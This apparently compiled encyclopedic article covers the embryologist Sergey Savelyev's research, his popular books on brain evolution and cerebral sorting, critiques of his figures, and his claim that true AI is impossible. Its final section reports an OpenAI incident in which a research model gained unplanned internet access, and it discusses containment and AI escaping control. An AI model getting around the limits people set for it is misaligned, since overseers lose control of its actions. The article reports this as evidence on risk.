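# Sergey Savelyev: the career, books and public views of a Russian brain researcher

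## Training, laboratory post and research on the embryonic brain

Sergey Vyacheslavovich Savelyev (born in Moscow on 7 March 1959) is a Russian embryologist who studies how brains form before birth and how they evolved. Since 1984 he has worked at the Institute of Human Morphology in Moscow. It is now called the Avtsyn Research Institute of Human Morphology, and its researchers publish under the name of the Petrovsky National Research Centre of Surgery. He became widely known through popular books and online lectures, and specialists have repeatedly criticised the claims he makes in them. His scientific papers are mostly about embryos and appear under the spellings Saveliev, Savel'ev and Савельев.

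Savelyev's research on the embryonic brain centres on neurulation, when a flat plate of cells in the embryo folds into the tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord. In humans this happens in the fourth week after fertilisation. Savelyev also has a background in cytoarchitectonics, the division of the brain into areas by the type and arrangement of their cells under a microscope. His third field is paleoneurology, the study of how brains evolved. Soft tissue rarely survives, so paleoneurologists usually work from endocasts, natural or artificial casts of the inside of fossil skulls, which show the size and outer form of the brain but not its cells.

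The main source for Savelyev's early career is a biographical summary at Encyclopedia.pub, an online encyclopedia. According to this summary, he graduated from the biology and chemistry faculty of MGZPI, the Moscow correspondence pedagogical institute, then worked at the Brain Institute of the Soviet Academy of Medical Sciences before moving to his present institute in 1984. At the Brain Institute he studied cytoarchitectonics and differences between individual brains. He later drew on this experience when he proposed sorting people by brain structure.

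Savelyev's later career is better documented. His 2012 article *The early embryonal anomalies of human brain* cites his own papers on amphibian embryos from as early as 1985. Its contact note lists him as a doctor of biological sciences (the higher of Russia's two research degrees), professor, and head of the institute's laboratory of nervous system development, but gives no dates for the doctorate or the start of the post. It is unclear whether he still runs the laboratory. The author notes to Saveliev, Proshchina and colleagues (2025), *Morphogenetic Activity of Human Brain Neuroepithelium During Early Neurulation*, list him as a professor and mention no laboratory post, but they list no posts for his four co-authors either, so the omission is only weak evidence that he has left.

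### Tension as a signal in the embryo

Savelyev's main theoretical idea dates from the 1980s and starts from a puzzle about birth defects. In 1921 the embryologist Charles Stockard concluded that a single substance can produce every known type of malformation, that many different substances can produce the same one, and that the type depends on when the damage occurs. Savelyev infers that such different causes must all upset one common, easily disturbed process, which he thinks is mechanical.

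Cells in the early neural plate develop differently depending on where they lie, and embryologists call the cues that guide them positional information. In Savelyev's account, the cue is tension. The plate is a sheet of connected cells under stretch, and the size and direction of the stretch vary from place to place. Ion channels in the cell membrane respond to the stretch, which shifts the balance of ions inside the cell and changes which genes it expresses. The products of those genes alter the cell's shape, which changes the tension across the sheet and starts the cycle again.

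He tested the idea on embryos of four amphibian species by briefly stretching or compressing the layer that gives rise to the nervous system. Doing this before the neural plate had formed stopped neurulation almost as soon as it began. Deforming the plate itself caused local damage, and by changing the place and direction of the force he could produce different forms of anencephaly (the absence of most of the brain), as well as brain hernias and split spines. X-ray measurements showed that chlorine levels rose inside stretched cells after seven minutes, while potassium and calcium levels did not change.

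These experiments intervened directly in development, and they make a fair case that mechanical force can make an amphibian brain develop abnormally. It is harder to judge how reliably this happens, because Savelyev's summary in the 2012 article gives no sample sizes. His human evidence is weaker. It includes embryos that had implanted in a fallopian tube, where the walls squeeze the head unevenly, and he reports that cells multiply faster where the brain wall goes slack. But tubal embryos also have other problems, such as a poor blood supply, and nobody can vary the pressure on them while holding everything else constant.

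Savelyev also sorts human malformations into three groups, according to which part of the neural tube failed to close. By his timetable, closure begins on day 22 and finishes around the midbrain by day 23, at the front of the head by day 24 and along the spinal cord by day 26. The spinal cord is therefore exposed to harm for longer, which would explain why spinal defects are common and midbrain defects rare. The explanation is attractive, but it depends only on the timetable and would hold equally well if the signal between cells were chemical.

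According to Encyclopedia.pub, Savelyev proved the much larger claim that in early development "cell fate is determined not by the genome" but by biomechanical interactions between cells. His own article does not support this. It describes a cycle that starts when gene products change the shape of cells, and in which tension acts by changing which genes are active in which region. He kept this view in a one-page abstract, *Evolution of Amphibian Embryonic Brain Morphogenesis* (2020), where he treats the shaping of the brain as a way of distributing gene activity over time and space.

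The moderate version, in which mechanics and genes act on each other, has some outside support. Saveliev and colleagues cite 2021 experiments in which Karzbrun and colleagues formed human neural tubes in the laboratory. The shape of the tube depended on both molecular gradients and the geometry of the tissue.

### Temporary folds in the human neural plate

The 2025 paper also studies shape, this time in human embryos. It appeared online in the Russian journal *Morphology* in October 2025 and in the first issue of 2026. Standard accounts of human neurulation rely on the Carnegie collection in the United States, whose numbered stages embryologists use as a common timeline of development. The first signs of a nervous system appear at stage 8, and the neural plate starts to become a tube at stage 10. Savelyev and his colleagues argue that the interval between these stages is poorly described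 because earlier researchers had very few specimens, some of them abnormal, and usually reconstructed the embryo from stained sections without seeing its outer surface.

The researchers examined 18 embryos from autopsies of women aged 19 to 27 who had died in accidents, material that the laboratory has gathered since May 1984. Staff fixed each specimen whole, dissected it under a low-power microscope and photographed the embryo. They then cut the embryo into sections ten micrometres thick and stained them.

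The paper describes a quick succession of ridges on the unstained surface. Two clearly separated neural folds, about 0.8 millimetres long, appear at the head end, the inner one slightly shorter than the outer. Within hours, temporary folds rise along the midline of the plate. These merge with the front folds and disappear, leaving a horseshoe-shaped head region with three folds around its edge. This border briefly separates the future brain completely from the surrounding tissue and the future spinal cord. Then the horseshoe partly straightens, the middle of the embryo sags, and the tube begins to close at three or four separate points of contact.

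The paper also corrects the chronology of somites, the paired blocks of tissue that are the first segments of the body. In the usual textbook account, they start to form when the neural groove and the front folds appear. The paper reports at least one somite already forming at that moment and concludes that the process begins somewhat earlier, though it does not specify how much. It also reports that the first two somites arise as a single block, which divides a few hours later.

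The main difficulty is that the folds are not visible in stained sections. The paper attributes this to the loose packing of the cells, which may be right, and which would explain why researchers who worked from sections missed the folds for decades. But it also means the standard method cannot confirm that the folds exist. Ridges on the surface of a soft, fixed embryo might come from shrinkage or handling, which the paper does not discuss. It also does not give the interval between death and fixation, or say how many of the 18 embryos showed each kind of fold. The statement that a fold lasts a few hours is an inference from placing dead embryos in order of age.

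The paper says that the role of the folds is not entirely clear and suggests that they may help to encode positional information, which would connect them with Savelyev's older theory. The researchers measured neither tension nor gene activity, so the connection remains a guess. They also call the double and triple folds specific to humans, a bolder claim because they examined no other species for the paper. They add that any revision of the standard stages would need a larger number of embryos studied both whole and in section.

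No independent replication is known. The nearest precedent is Savelyev's own 2002 monograph, which divided stages 8 to 10 into ten substages, and the new paper partly re-examines preparations he already had. Two external reviewers read it before publication, but a real test would require another laboratory with its own intact embryos of this age, and very few exist. Such a test would be worthwhile because failures of the neural tube to close affect 0.5 to 2 in every thousand pregnancies, and a better timetable of normal closure would help researchers understand them.

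### The collection, the atlas and a mammoth's brain

The collection behind this work has some recognition outside Russia. *The collection of human brain development*, an entry on the website of the Federation of European Neuroscience Societies, describes the institute's preserved specimens and microscope slides on the development and evolution of the nervous system, and lists the federation's online history project as a supporter. According to Encyclopedia.pub, Savelyev was the first to examine and photograph an 11-day human embryo, but this should be treated as a biographer's claim. The embryos in the 2025 paper are older.

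Savelyev's stereoscopic atlas of the human brain was published in Moscow in 1996. It uses paired photographs to give an impression of depth, which is useful for an organ as folded as the brain. According to the same summary, the atlas won the Russian Academy of Medical Sciences' Shevkunenko prize for the best work on topographical anatomy and operative surgery for 2001. The summary also describes it as the first such atlas in the world.

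His best-documented work in paleoneurology concerns an actual brain, which is unusual in a field that relies mostly on endocasts. In August 2010 a mammoth carcass about 39,000 years old, later named Yuka, was found on the Laptev Sea coast of Siberia with the brain still in the skull. When the plan to study the brain in Moscow became public, Antara (2013) reported that Albert Protopopov, a scientist from Yakutia, hoped it would reveal aspects of mammoth behaviour. According to Encyclopedia.pub, Savelyev headed the working group, which drew on his own institute, the Yakut academy of sciences and the Paleontological Institute in Moscow.

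The first results came out in October 2014, with Anastasia Kharlamova of Savelyev's institute as lead author. The team had opened the mammoth's skull with an angle grinder, a dental drill and chisels, according to CBS News' *Woolly mammoth mummy yields well-preserved brain* (2014), and scanned the brain by computed tomography and magnetic resonance imaging. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, had kept its structure well, and the forebrain less well. The brain had shrunk and was 45 percent smaller in volume than the cavity that held it. It may have thawed and refrozen several times in storage.

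*The mummified brain of a pleistocene woolly mammoth* (Kharlamova, Saveliev and colleagues, 2015) followed in the *Journal of Comparative Neurology* with a fuller comparison. It estimated the brain's weight at between 4,230 and 4,340 grams and compared its scans with those of three African elephants. The amygdala, the corpus callosum (the bridge between the hemispheres), the cerebellum and the degree of folding all resembled the elephants'. The researchers concluded that the elephant family probably shares one type of brain. They could not say how much mammoth brains varied, because they had only one, badly shrunken and from an animal that died at six to nine years old. The anatomical work is solid, but it bears on behaviour only by analogy with living elephants.

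### Geckos in orbit

Savelyev's group has also studied the effects of weightlessness on animals. In one experiment, clawed-frog tadpoles spent 11.5 days on a satellite during early development. *Reproduction and the Early Development of Vertebrates in Space*, a 2021 review by Proshchina, Gulimova, Savelyev and colleagues, reports that the tadpoles' brains were 7 percent larger than those of ground controls and had 30 percent more white matter, while their retinas were 60 percent smaller. The authors could not fully explain the changes.

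Geckos became the group's main animal because their feet grip surfaces in weightlessness, which spares them the stress of floating. On a 30-day flight, thick-toed geckos spent 99.9 percent of the time attached, and some played with a collar that had come loose. *Reptiles in Space Missions* (Gulimova, Proshchina and colleagues, 2019) reports that all the geckos survived that flight and two shorter ones. For a planned 60-day experiment on reproduction, the group switched to ornate day geckos, mainly because they do not need to eat live insects.

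Four female geckos and one male went up on the satellite Foton-M No. 4 on 19 July 2014. All five were dead when it landed on 1 September, after 44.5 days. Savelyev, who supervised the experiment, spoke to reporters the next day. According to The Moscow Times' *Russian Sex Geckos 'Died Together in Space but Weren't Mummified'* (2014), he said the geckos had died about two days before landing and within hours of each other. He rejected reports that they were mummified, saying mummification would have taken at least a month, and blamed the life-support equipment for the deaths. In Interfax's *Biologists reluctant to continue gecko experiments till space hardware is reliable* (2014), he said he hoped not to take part in such flights again, but might reconsider once engineers had learned to build the hardware.

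Vladimir Sychev, who oversaw the biological side of the mission for another institute, disagreed. He said in Interfax's *Geckos killed by unknown space factor* (2014) that specialists at his institute could not establish the cause or time of death. The post-mortem had contradicted the first estimate, that the geckos died a day or two before landing, and the onboard video had stopped on 5 August. Geckos in a ground container with the same settings had survived, so Sychev suspected something specific to spaceflight, such as weightlessness, radiation or stress. That argument works only if the ground container reproduced the actual conditions on board, and according to the same report, the temperature in the spacecraft had dropped.

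In the 2021 review, Proshchina and colleagues name two possible causes, low temperature or a gradual loss of oxygen with a build-up of carbon dioxide, but do not choose between them. Both are closer to Savelyev's first suspicion than to Sychev's. The flight also did not settle whether geckos can breed in orbit. Before the cameras failed, they recorded elements of sexual behaviour, which Proshchina and colleagues describe as a first for any reptile, bird or mammal. The only eggs came from the control animals on the ground and were unfertilised. The group then designed an incubator to carry chameleon eggs into orbit for 60 days, but in 2021 the group was still waiting for funding and a flight.

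## His books on brain evolution and on sorting people by brain structure

Savelyev's best-known ideas appear in four popular books from the Moscow publisher Vedi. *The Emergence of the Human Brain* (*Возникновение мозга человека*, 2010) and *The Poverty of the Brain* (*Нищета мозга*, 2014) discuss how the brain evolved and why, in his view, it works so poorly. *Variability and Genius* (*Изменчивость и гениальность*, 2012) and *Cerebral Sorting* (*Церебральный сортинг*, 2016) cover differences between individual brains and how society could use them.

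Across these books, Savelyev argues that human ancestors selected one another for social behaviour, that this selection left people with unusually different brains, and that a good enough scanner could therefore show what each person is suited for. The second and third claims could each be false even if the one before it is true.

### How the human brain arose

Savelyev's general theory of brain evolution, the theory of transitional environments, is that the nervous system underwent its major reorganisations while animals were moving from one kind of habitat to another. According to Encyclopedia.pub, he uses it to explain the origin of chordates (the group that includes all backboned animals), early aquatic vertebrates, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals.

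The idea is reasonable, since a new habitat puts new demands on the senses and on movement, but it fits almost any outcome. Every major group of land animals has ancestors that changed habitat at some point, so one can always find a transition near a change in the brain. Many animals also live at the water's edge, or move between trees and ground, without any dramatic change in their brains. Testing the theory would require specifying which transitions should change the brain, and how, before anyone looks at the fossils. Fossils can also settle only part of the question, because endocasts don't show the brain's cells.

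Savelyev proposed neurobiological explanations for upright walking in humans and for the brain areas that handle speech and association. The more usual explanation for upright walking is climate. The Bulgarian popular-science magazine Priroda (2022) describes it as a response to drier conditions and the spread of open country, and dates the change to between 4 and 5.4 million years ago, in *Ardipithecus ramidus*. Fossils found alongside *Ardipithecus* suggest that it lived in woodland, which weakens that account. But the magazine also gives the animal's brain volume as about 325 cubic centimetres, roughly a quarter of a modern human's. Upright walking therefore came long before most brain growth, and any explanation based on the brain has to work for a very small one.

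In *The Poverty of the Brain*, Savelyev gives most weight to selection within the human line. He argues that general biological laws shaped our distant ancestors, but that in the human period natural selection was replaced by "artificial" selection, in which people selected one another. Communities, he says, favoured those who could share food with non-relatives, keep up fragile relationships and follow simple rules, and got rid of those who could not. The book marks its passages on this social selection with a small picture of a French gallows for mass executions. Savelyev calls social selection the fastest and most brutal in the planet's history and credits it with producing a socially adapted brain in only a few million years.

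The claim about speed is wrong as stated, since bacteria evolve resistance to drugs within days and breeders have transformed dogs within centuries. The core idea is more plausible. Groups do exclude, punish and execute people, and this will change the population if the traits involved are partly inherited and the victims have fewer children than they otherwise would have. Supporting the argument would require evidence that this happened often enough and that it acted on particular brain structures.

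Savelyev's account also does not easily explain his next claim, that artificial selection left humans with enormous individual variability. Selection in one direction usually reduces inherited variation, because it removes people at one end of the range. A breeder who keeps only the calmest dogs, for example, ends up with dogs that are more alike in temperament. It is possible that societies rewarded many different kinds of brain at once, which would better support his conclusion, but that is a different process from weeding out the unsociable.

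Human brains have also become smaller since the Stone Age. In Discover's *If Modern Humans Are So Smart, Why Are Our Brains Shrinking?*, the anthropologist John Hawks says the average male brain has shrunk from 1,500 to 1,350 cubic centimetres in 20,000 years, a loss of 10 percent. Women's brains shrank by about the same proportion. Smaller bodies probably account for some of the loss. Scientific American explained that human bodies also shrank over the past 10,000 years, and that a smaller body needs a smaller nervous system. Anyone who attributes the shrinkage to social selection has to subtract this effect first. Even then, total volume could not show whether the structures that Savelyev considers social had grown or shrunk.

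The anthropologist Stanislav Drobyshevsky and the science journalist Sokolov published a detailed and very negative review of the 2010 book on Antropogenez.ru, a Russian website about human evolution. Sokolov is most likely Alexander Sokolov, who edits the site, although his first name sometimes appears as Sergey. In the preface to *The Poverty of the Brain*, Savelyev is more modest than in the chapters. He calls his reasoning an extremely personal view and does not claim that it is universal or absolutely reliable.

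### Five paradoxes and their numbers

The first chapter of *The Poverty of the Brain* is about physical limits on thought. Savelyev describes five "paradoxes": the immune system treats the brain as a foreign body, the brain cannot raise its metabolism above a certain level, blood reaches its regions unevenly, the fluid around it circulates at different rates in different people, and the brain gains no new neurons after birth. Much of the background is ordinary physiology, though the chapter's numbers are less reliable. The brain does have almost no energy reserves, for example, and blood flow does rise in the regions that are working hardest.

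His figures for the brain's energy use apply to young men weighing 75 kilograms with brains of 1,320 grams. He writes that the brain uses 20 to 25 percent of the body's oxygen and 8 to 9 percent of its "metabolic compounds" during sleep, and up to 38 percent of the oxygen and 25 percent of the food during the most intensive work. He thinks most people can keep up that level of work for only two or three weeks.

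The oxygen figure for sleep is close to the standard measurement of about 20 percent for a person at rest. But it is hard to reconcile with the 8 to 9 percent figure, because the body uses oxygen to burn its fuel, so an organ's share of the oxygen should be close to its share of the fuel. The peak figure of 38 percent is even more doubtful. If the rest of the body's oxygen use stayed the same, the brain would have to roughly double its own consumption to go from 20 or 25 percent to 38. Measurements during demanding mental tasks show the brain's total energy use rising by a few percent at most.

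Savelyev explains much of human behaviour by the energy that thinking requires. In his account, the brain avoids work to save energy and rewards idleness with endorphins, the body's own opiate-like substances, and most of the world's population lives in this state of permanent rest. People may well avoid mental effort, but if hard thinking uses little extra energy, saving energy is a poor explanation for it.

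One of his examples also fails on simple arithmetic. To show that brainstorming is useless, he claims that ten office workers form half as many new connections in five hours as one idler forms on a sofa in 50 hours. Both come to 50 brain-hours. Savelyev also says that each neuron forms two or three new connections a day whether the person is idle or busy, and that long periods of hard work can raise this to four or five. By those figures, the office workers should form at least as many connections as the idler.

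His largest error concerns the cerebrospinal fluid, which surrounds the brain and fills its cavities. Small networks of blood vessels called choroid plexuses produce it. Savelyev writes that all the water in the body passes through them in 5 to 12 hours, and compares the flow through the brain to a stream from a tap about 3 millimetres wide. A man of 75 kilograms contains about 45 litres of water, so even at the slower rate, 90 litres would pass through them each day. The standard estimate of fluid production is about half a litre a day, 180 times less.

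The fifth paradox is partly right. People are born with most of the neurons they will ever have, and researchers still dispute whether adults make any new ones. But Savelyev is wrong to say that cell division in the rodent hippocampus, a region important for memory, stops two or three months after birth. Rodents keep producing neurons there as adults.

None of this affects his laboratory work on embryos, which rests on different evidence. But readers should not rely on figures in his popular books without checking them, even figures about basic physiology.

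### From individual variability to cerebral sorting

Savelyev's proposal for sorting people starts from individual variability, the differences between people in the size and structure of the same brain areas. Encyclopedia.pub describes cerebral sorting as using a high-resolution tomograph (a scanner that images the inside of the body) to judge a person's abilities from the structure of their brain. The idea came from his early work at the Brain Institute, which also covered the anatomy of giftedness, and it has remained central to his popular writing. The Bulgarian edition of what appears to be the same book, *Brain Evolution and Social Selection* (2024), is subtitled *Cerebral Sorting After the End of Natural Selection*.

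Researchers looked for signs of talent in brain anatomy long before Savelyev's proposal. According to Scientific American's *High-Aptitude Minds*, Albert Einstein's brain was cut into 240 pieces after he died in 1955, and researchers have measured them ever since in the hope of explaining his intellect.

In *The Poverty of the Brain*, Savelyev relies on a Soviet case from 1925, in which the anatomist B. K. Gindtse compared the brain vessels of Pavel Nekrasov, a Moscow mathematics professor, with those of a former cab driver. By Savelyev's account, the cab driver's blood supply was one and a half to two times poorer, and the surface area of the vessels differed almost tenfold. He concludes that regular intellectual work had kept the professor's brain supplied with blood and preserved his mind to the end of his life. He adds that Gindtse saw similarly well-developed circulation in two poets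 and two other professors.

A comparison of two men cannot support this, because a professor and a cab driver in early twentieth-century Moscow probably also differed in diet, drinking, illness and medical care, all of which can damage blood vessels. The case also raises a problem for sorting people by brain structure. If a lifetime of mathematics improved Nekrasov's circulation, his anatomy was partly a result of his career. Using a scanner to pick out brains like his would partly select people who had already had the chance to do intellectual work.

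His better evidence concerns the choroid plexuses. He cites a 2011 study by Yuneman and colleagues in which the size of these structures was unrelated to sex or brain mass. He infers that fluid exchange differs several-fold between people and that this may limit even an outstanding intellect. The variation in size may well be real, but the effect on intellect is speculation, because a difference in fluid exchange doesn't necessarily change how people think.

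### Would the sorting work?

Savelyev is right that brain areas differ greatly between people. The primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, varies about two- to threefold in size among healthy adults. The borders of many areas do not line up reliably with the folds of the cortex, so anatomists usually have to examine the cells under a microscope to find them. This variation supports his premise but makes his method harder to use on living people, whose brains cannot be examined that way.

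The figures in circulation for the scanner resolution needed are second-hand. A 2017 LiveJournal post gives the resolution required for sorting as one micron (a thousandth of a millimetre) and cites Savelyev as saying that the best available is 100 microns. One micron makes sense if the aim is to see individual cells clearly, since the body of a typical neuron is some 10 to 20 microns across. The 100-micron figure is generous for scans of living people. Ordinary hospital scans have a resolution of about one millimetre, and the best research scanners reach a few tenths of a millimetre.

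Improving the resolution of a brain scan from 100 microns to one takes a million times as many points, because the image has to be 100 times finer in each of three directions. A brain of about 1,300 cubic centimetres would need 1.3 quadrillion points. In magnetic resonance imaging, the signal comes from the tissue inside each point, so a point with a millionth of the volume gives about a millionth of the signal. A living brain also shifts by far more than a micron with every heartbeat. X-rays can produce sharper images, but scanning a whole human head at that resolution would need an unacceptable dose of radiation.

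The blogger mentions micro-optical sectioning tomography, a technique that has mapped a mouse brain at one-micron resolution. It slices the brain as it takes the images, so it cannot be used to choose among living candidates.

A weaker version of the proposal is possible today. Researchers can see some features of the cortex's layers in living people, including the stripe of nerve fibres that marks the primary visual cortex. They can also fit a person's scan to an atlas based on dissected brains. But such an atlas gives an area's probable position based on other people, and Savelyev's method depends on the individual differences that this estimate averages out.

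Even a perfect scanner would be useful only if brain structure predicted ability. The measure with the most data is total brain volume, which is cruder than anything Savelyev proposes. His audience does not always see the difference, and the same blogger advises starting the search with people who wear a size 63 hat. Studies that pool many samples typically find a correlation of about 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence test scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring that correlation gives the share of the variation in test scores that brain volume accounts for, which is about 6 percent.

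Some simple calculations show what this would mean for sorting, if both measures follow the usual bell curve:

| Use of brain volume | Result at a correlation of 0.24 | Result by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Guess which of two people has the higher test score | Right about 58% of the time | 50% |
| Pick the top tenth by brain volume | Average score of about 106 | 100 |
| Pick the top 2% by brain volume, hoping for scores above 130 | About 7% of those picked succeed | About 2% |

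The correlation is real, and in the last row it triples the success rate. But 93 of every 100 people chosen as exceptional would not be exceptional, and the sorters would miss the great majority of people who were. An ordinary test would do much better and cost less.

Savelyev could fairly reply that total volume is the wrong measure, and that the sizes of particular areas would predict particular talents. He may be right, and nobody can rule it out without the scanner. But a researcher who compared 100 areas between gifted and ordinary people, at the usual 5 percent significance threshold, should expect about five false discoveries if none of the areas mattered. A few dissected brains of famous people provide no good way to tell these from real discoveries. That would take thousands of scanned people, predictions made in advance and a second sample to check them on.

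In *The Poverty of the Brain*, Savelyev dismisses functional magnetic resonance imaging and positron emission tomography, which locate brain activity by tracking blood flow or radioactive tracers. He objects that they ignore individual differences in blood vessels, and that nobody has scanned people and then checked the results against the cells of the same brains after death. Until someone does, he writes, the results have as little scientific value as the intelligence quotient.

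Savelyev's demand for that check is reasonable, but he goes too far in treating the methods as worthless without it. For example, researchers can compare the same person's brain in two conditions, which removes much of the problem of differences between people's blood vessels. Cerebral sorting has not passed the check either. Because Savelyev rejects intelligence tests, he needs another measure of ability to show that his sorting works. Career success is the obvious candidate, but it also depends on schooling, money and luck, and his example of Nekrasov suggests that a career may itself change the brain.

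### An earlier method: the pineal gland

Savelyev had already tried, on a smaller scale, to infer a person's mental condition from brain anatomy. According to Encyclopedia.pub, in 2009 he developed a way to identify hidden signs of schizophrenia from the presence or absence of stones and empty cavities in the pineal gland, a small gland deep in the brain that produces the hormone melatonin. Unlike the borders between cortical areas, these stones are easy to see on an ordinary scan.

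They are also common in healthy adults and become more so with age, so a useful test would have to separate the effects of illness from those of ageing. Encyclopedia.pub gives no sample size or error rate for the method. The error rate is crucial because schizophrenia affects fewer than one person in 100. Suppose a test identified 90 percent of people with the illness and cleared 90 percent of those without it, which would be very good for a single anatomical sign. Among 1,000 people, ten of them ill, it would flag nine of the ill and 99 of the healthy, so only one in 12 of those flagged would have schizophrenia.

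## His popular lectures and his claim that true artificial intelligence is impossible

Savelyev first reached a wide audience through the press. On 22 July 2010, the year *The Emergence of the Human Brain* came out, the mass-market daily Komsomolskaya Pravda published Svetlana Kuzina's interview with him. The headline, "Weight in society depends on the weight of the brain", was much cruder than his argument about differences between particular brain areas. Such headlines may help explain why some of his followers ended up talking about hat sizes.

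By March 2013 he had a personal website with a list of his books. In April the magazine Nauka i Zhizn (Science and Life) described the mammoth project as the world's first study of a mammoth's brain. The online channel Poznavatelnoe TV ("Educational TV") gave him his own page, and his lectures also spread on YouTube. The size of his audience at any given date is unclear.

Online lectures suited Savelyev's material, but they don't require the outside review that his 2025 embryo paper went through. A listener who hears a figure for the brain's energy use has no reference to look up. Savelyev's professorship and doctorate are genuine, but he earned them in a much narrower field than his lectures cover.

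### The VRAL anti-prize

In 2018 Savelyev received the VRAL anti-prize, a mock Russian award for spreading pseudoscience whose acronym spells the Russian word for "lied". Antropogenez.ru, which published the hostile review of his 2010 book, organises the prize. According to vechnayamolodost.ru's *Finalists of the LIAR 2020*, Antropogenez.ru's editor, Alexander Sokolov, heads the organising committee. He probably also co-wrote the review, so the prize and the review are not fully independent criticisms.

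A jury votes for the winner. At the first award, in October 2016, the organisers asked jurors who had most successfully "carried the light of ignorance to the masses", according to vechnayamolodost.ru (2016). The jurors chose the biologist Irina Ermakova, who campaigned against genetically modified food and believed that men had evolved from hermaphrodite Amazons. Korowski notes in *Antiheroes of Russian Science* that Ermakova is a doctor of biological sciences, the same degree that Savelyev holds.

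The 2016 instruction covered both how wrong people are and how many others they persuade, so Savelyev's award partly reflects his popularity.

In 2020 the jury's 11 members included a psychiatrist, a psychophysiologist and a palaeontologist, but also an astronomer, a historian, an archaeologist and a radiochemist. If the 2018 jury was similar, most of its members were judging Savelyev from outside his field. They could still recognise basic errors, and his books contain some. But the award adds little to the case that critics have made against him by identifying specific mistakes.

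Some accounts say he received the title of "honorary academician", the main prize, while others say "corresponding member", which in real Russian academies is the rank below full academician. Either is plausible, because the organisers have also given lesser awards. In 2020 the main prize, a figure of a sad reptilian with a diploma, went to the anti-vaccination author Galina Chervonskaya, while the film director Nikita Mikhalkov, another finalist, received a separate award from a mock film academy.

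In September 2018, the announcement of that year's ten nominees described the prize as an award for contributions to pseudoscience. It is unclear what the jury held against Savelyev in particular, or whether he ever replied.

### What he claims about artificial intelligence

Savelyev is also known for claiming that true artificial intelligence is impossible and that the threat from it is a myth. No dated lecture or interview is available to establish his exact words, so it is unclear what he means by "true" or how he argues for the claim.

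Savelyev's claim that true artificial intelligence is impossible can be split into questions that evidence can help answer: whether current AI systems work like brains, whether machines can do intellectual work without working like brains, and whether such machines can be dangerous. His expertise is directly relevant only to how brains work.

### Do current networks work like brains?

In RT's *Neural Networks Have Little in Common with the Brain* (2026), Alexander Kugaevskikh said that the neural networks behind AI's current successes have little in common with the brain, despite their name. He runs a master's programme in the design of AI systems at ITMO University in St Petersburg.

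An artificial neuron is a short calculation that multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. During training, a program compares the network's output with the desired output and works backwards through the layers, adjusting each weight to reduce the error. Nobody has shown that the brain learns this way. Living neurons communicate through electrical pulses and chemicals, and they also grow new connections, which Savelyev emphasises in *The Poverty of the Brain*. In a standard artificial network, the layout stays fixed and only the weights change.

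Image-recognition networks resemble the brain in some ways, though they are far from reproducing it. Their early designers borrowed an idea from studies of the visual cortex, using many small detectors to look for the same feature in different parts of an image. Activity inside trained networks can also partly predict activity in the visual areas of a living brain.

Other researchers do try to build AI by copying the biological brain, an approach that Kugaevskikh calls neuromorphic. He says it has had some success but is not widely used. When asked about a project to digitise the brain and nervous system of a fly, he thought it would probably teach researchers more about brains than about AI. He suggested it might be more useful in medicine, for example in work on brain damage.

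Savelyev is right if his point is that today's AI is not a working model of the brain. But the shortcomings of current machines don't show that nobody could ever build such a model. To show that, he would need to identify an obstacle that applies to every future machine.

Savelyev's own embryology makes his claim that true artificial intelligence is impossible harder to support, because his tension theory relies entirely on physical processes. If such processes can build a brain in an embryo, it is not obvious why they could never produce intelligence elsewhere. Doing so might be extraordinarily difficult or require living tissue, but either claim would need its own argument.

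### Can machines do intellectual work anyway?

The evidence here is much less favourable to Savelyev. In July 2025 an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. The contest's graders gave it 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. It worked within the contestants' time limit of four and a half hours for each set of three problems.

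The olympiad sets new problems every year, so the model could not have memorised the solutions. Six problems is a small sample, but each requires a full written proof, so a lucky guess at the final answer earns few points.

The contest covers only part of a mathematician's job. People chose problems they knew had solutions, while much of the difficulty in research is finding a question that is both worthwhile and answerable. Even so, proving hard, unfamiliar statements is intellectual work by any ordinary standard, and the model did it without a brain-like design.

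Kugaevskikh accepts that networks differ from brains without dismissing AI's abilities. According to RuNews24's *"They Hallucinate and Don't Set Goals"* (2026), he thinks AI can already solve a wide range of tasks, form strategies and outdo people in breadth of knowledge.

### Can such machines be dangerous?

A machine can cause harm without resembling a brain. The risk depends more on what it can do, which systems it can reach and whether people can stop it.

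*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a case in which such control partly failed. After a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. Its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

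OpenAI has an interest in making its models look powerful and its precautions look thorough, but it also admits mistakes in its own test, which makes its account more credible. The incident is reasonable evidence against calling the threat a myth, if "threat" includes machines getting around the limits people set for them. It is much weaker evidence that AI could destroy humanity, because the model was pursuing the goal its testers gave it and did no damage.

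Kugaevskikh is closer to Savelyev on this point. RuNews24 presents his view as a reason not to fear superintelligence yet, because current systems make things up and do not set goals, and humanity is still far from handing them full control of complex systems. But handing over control is a human choice, and people may choose differently as the systems improve. The lack of self-chosen goals is also only partly reassuring. The headline of another RT article quotes Kugaevskikh as saying that AI works on the principle "I see the goal, I don't see obstacles". A system like that could do damage while pursuing a goal that a person gave it.

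Russian specialists also disagree about the risks from the information in AI systems. Kugaevskikh told RT that expanding neural networks' knowledge creates no new threats. In RT's *AI Already Works with Potentially Dangerous Knowledge* (2026), published the same day, Vasily Popkov, who heads a laboratory at Moscow State University that develops brain implants, said that AI already works with data that could be dangerous. Both may be right, because dangerous information existed long before AI, but a system that makes it easier to find and use can increase the risk.

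Brain experts disagree about AI. Mikhail Piradov, a vice-president of the Russian Academy of Sciences who directs the country's centre for neurology and neuroscience, takes almost the opposite view to Savelyev. In the Moskva news agency's *Artificial Intelligence Will Lead to the Death of Humanity* (2026), he warned that AI would bring humanity to a very sad end if it escaped society's control. He reasoned that algorithms that think faster than people would have no need for them.

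Piradov's argument is incomplete too. A machine that does not need people does not necessarily have a reason to harm them. It would also need a goal that conflicts with human survival and the means to achieve it. But he makes his prediction conditional on a loss of control, whereas calling the threat a myth rules out that possibility.

### What if he means consciousness?

Savelyev's best reply would be that "true" artificial intelligence means a conscious machine, or one that thinks as a person does. The olympiad result would then not refute his claim, since a correct proof does not show that the machine experiences anything.

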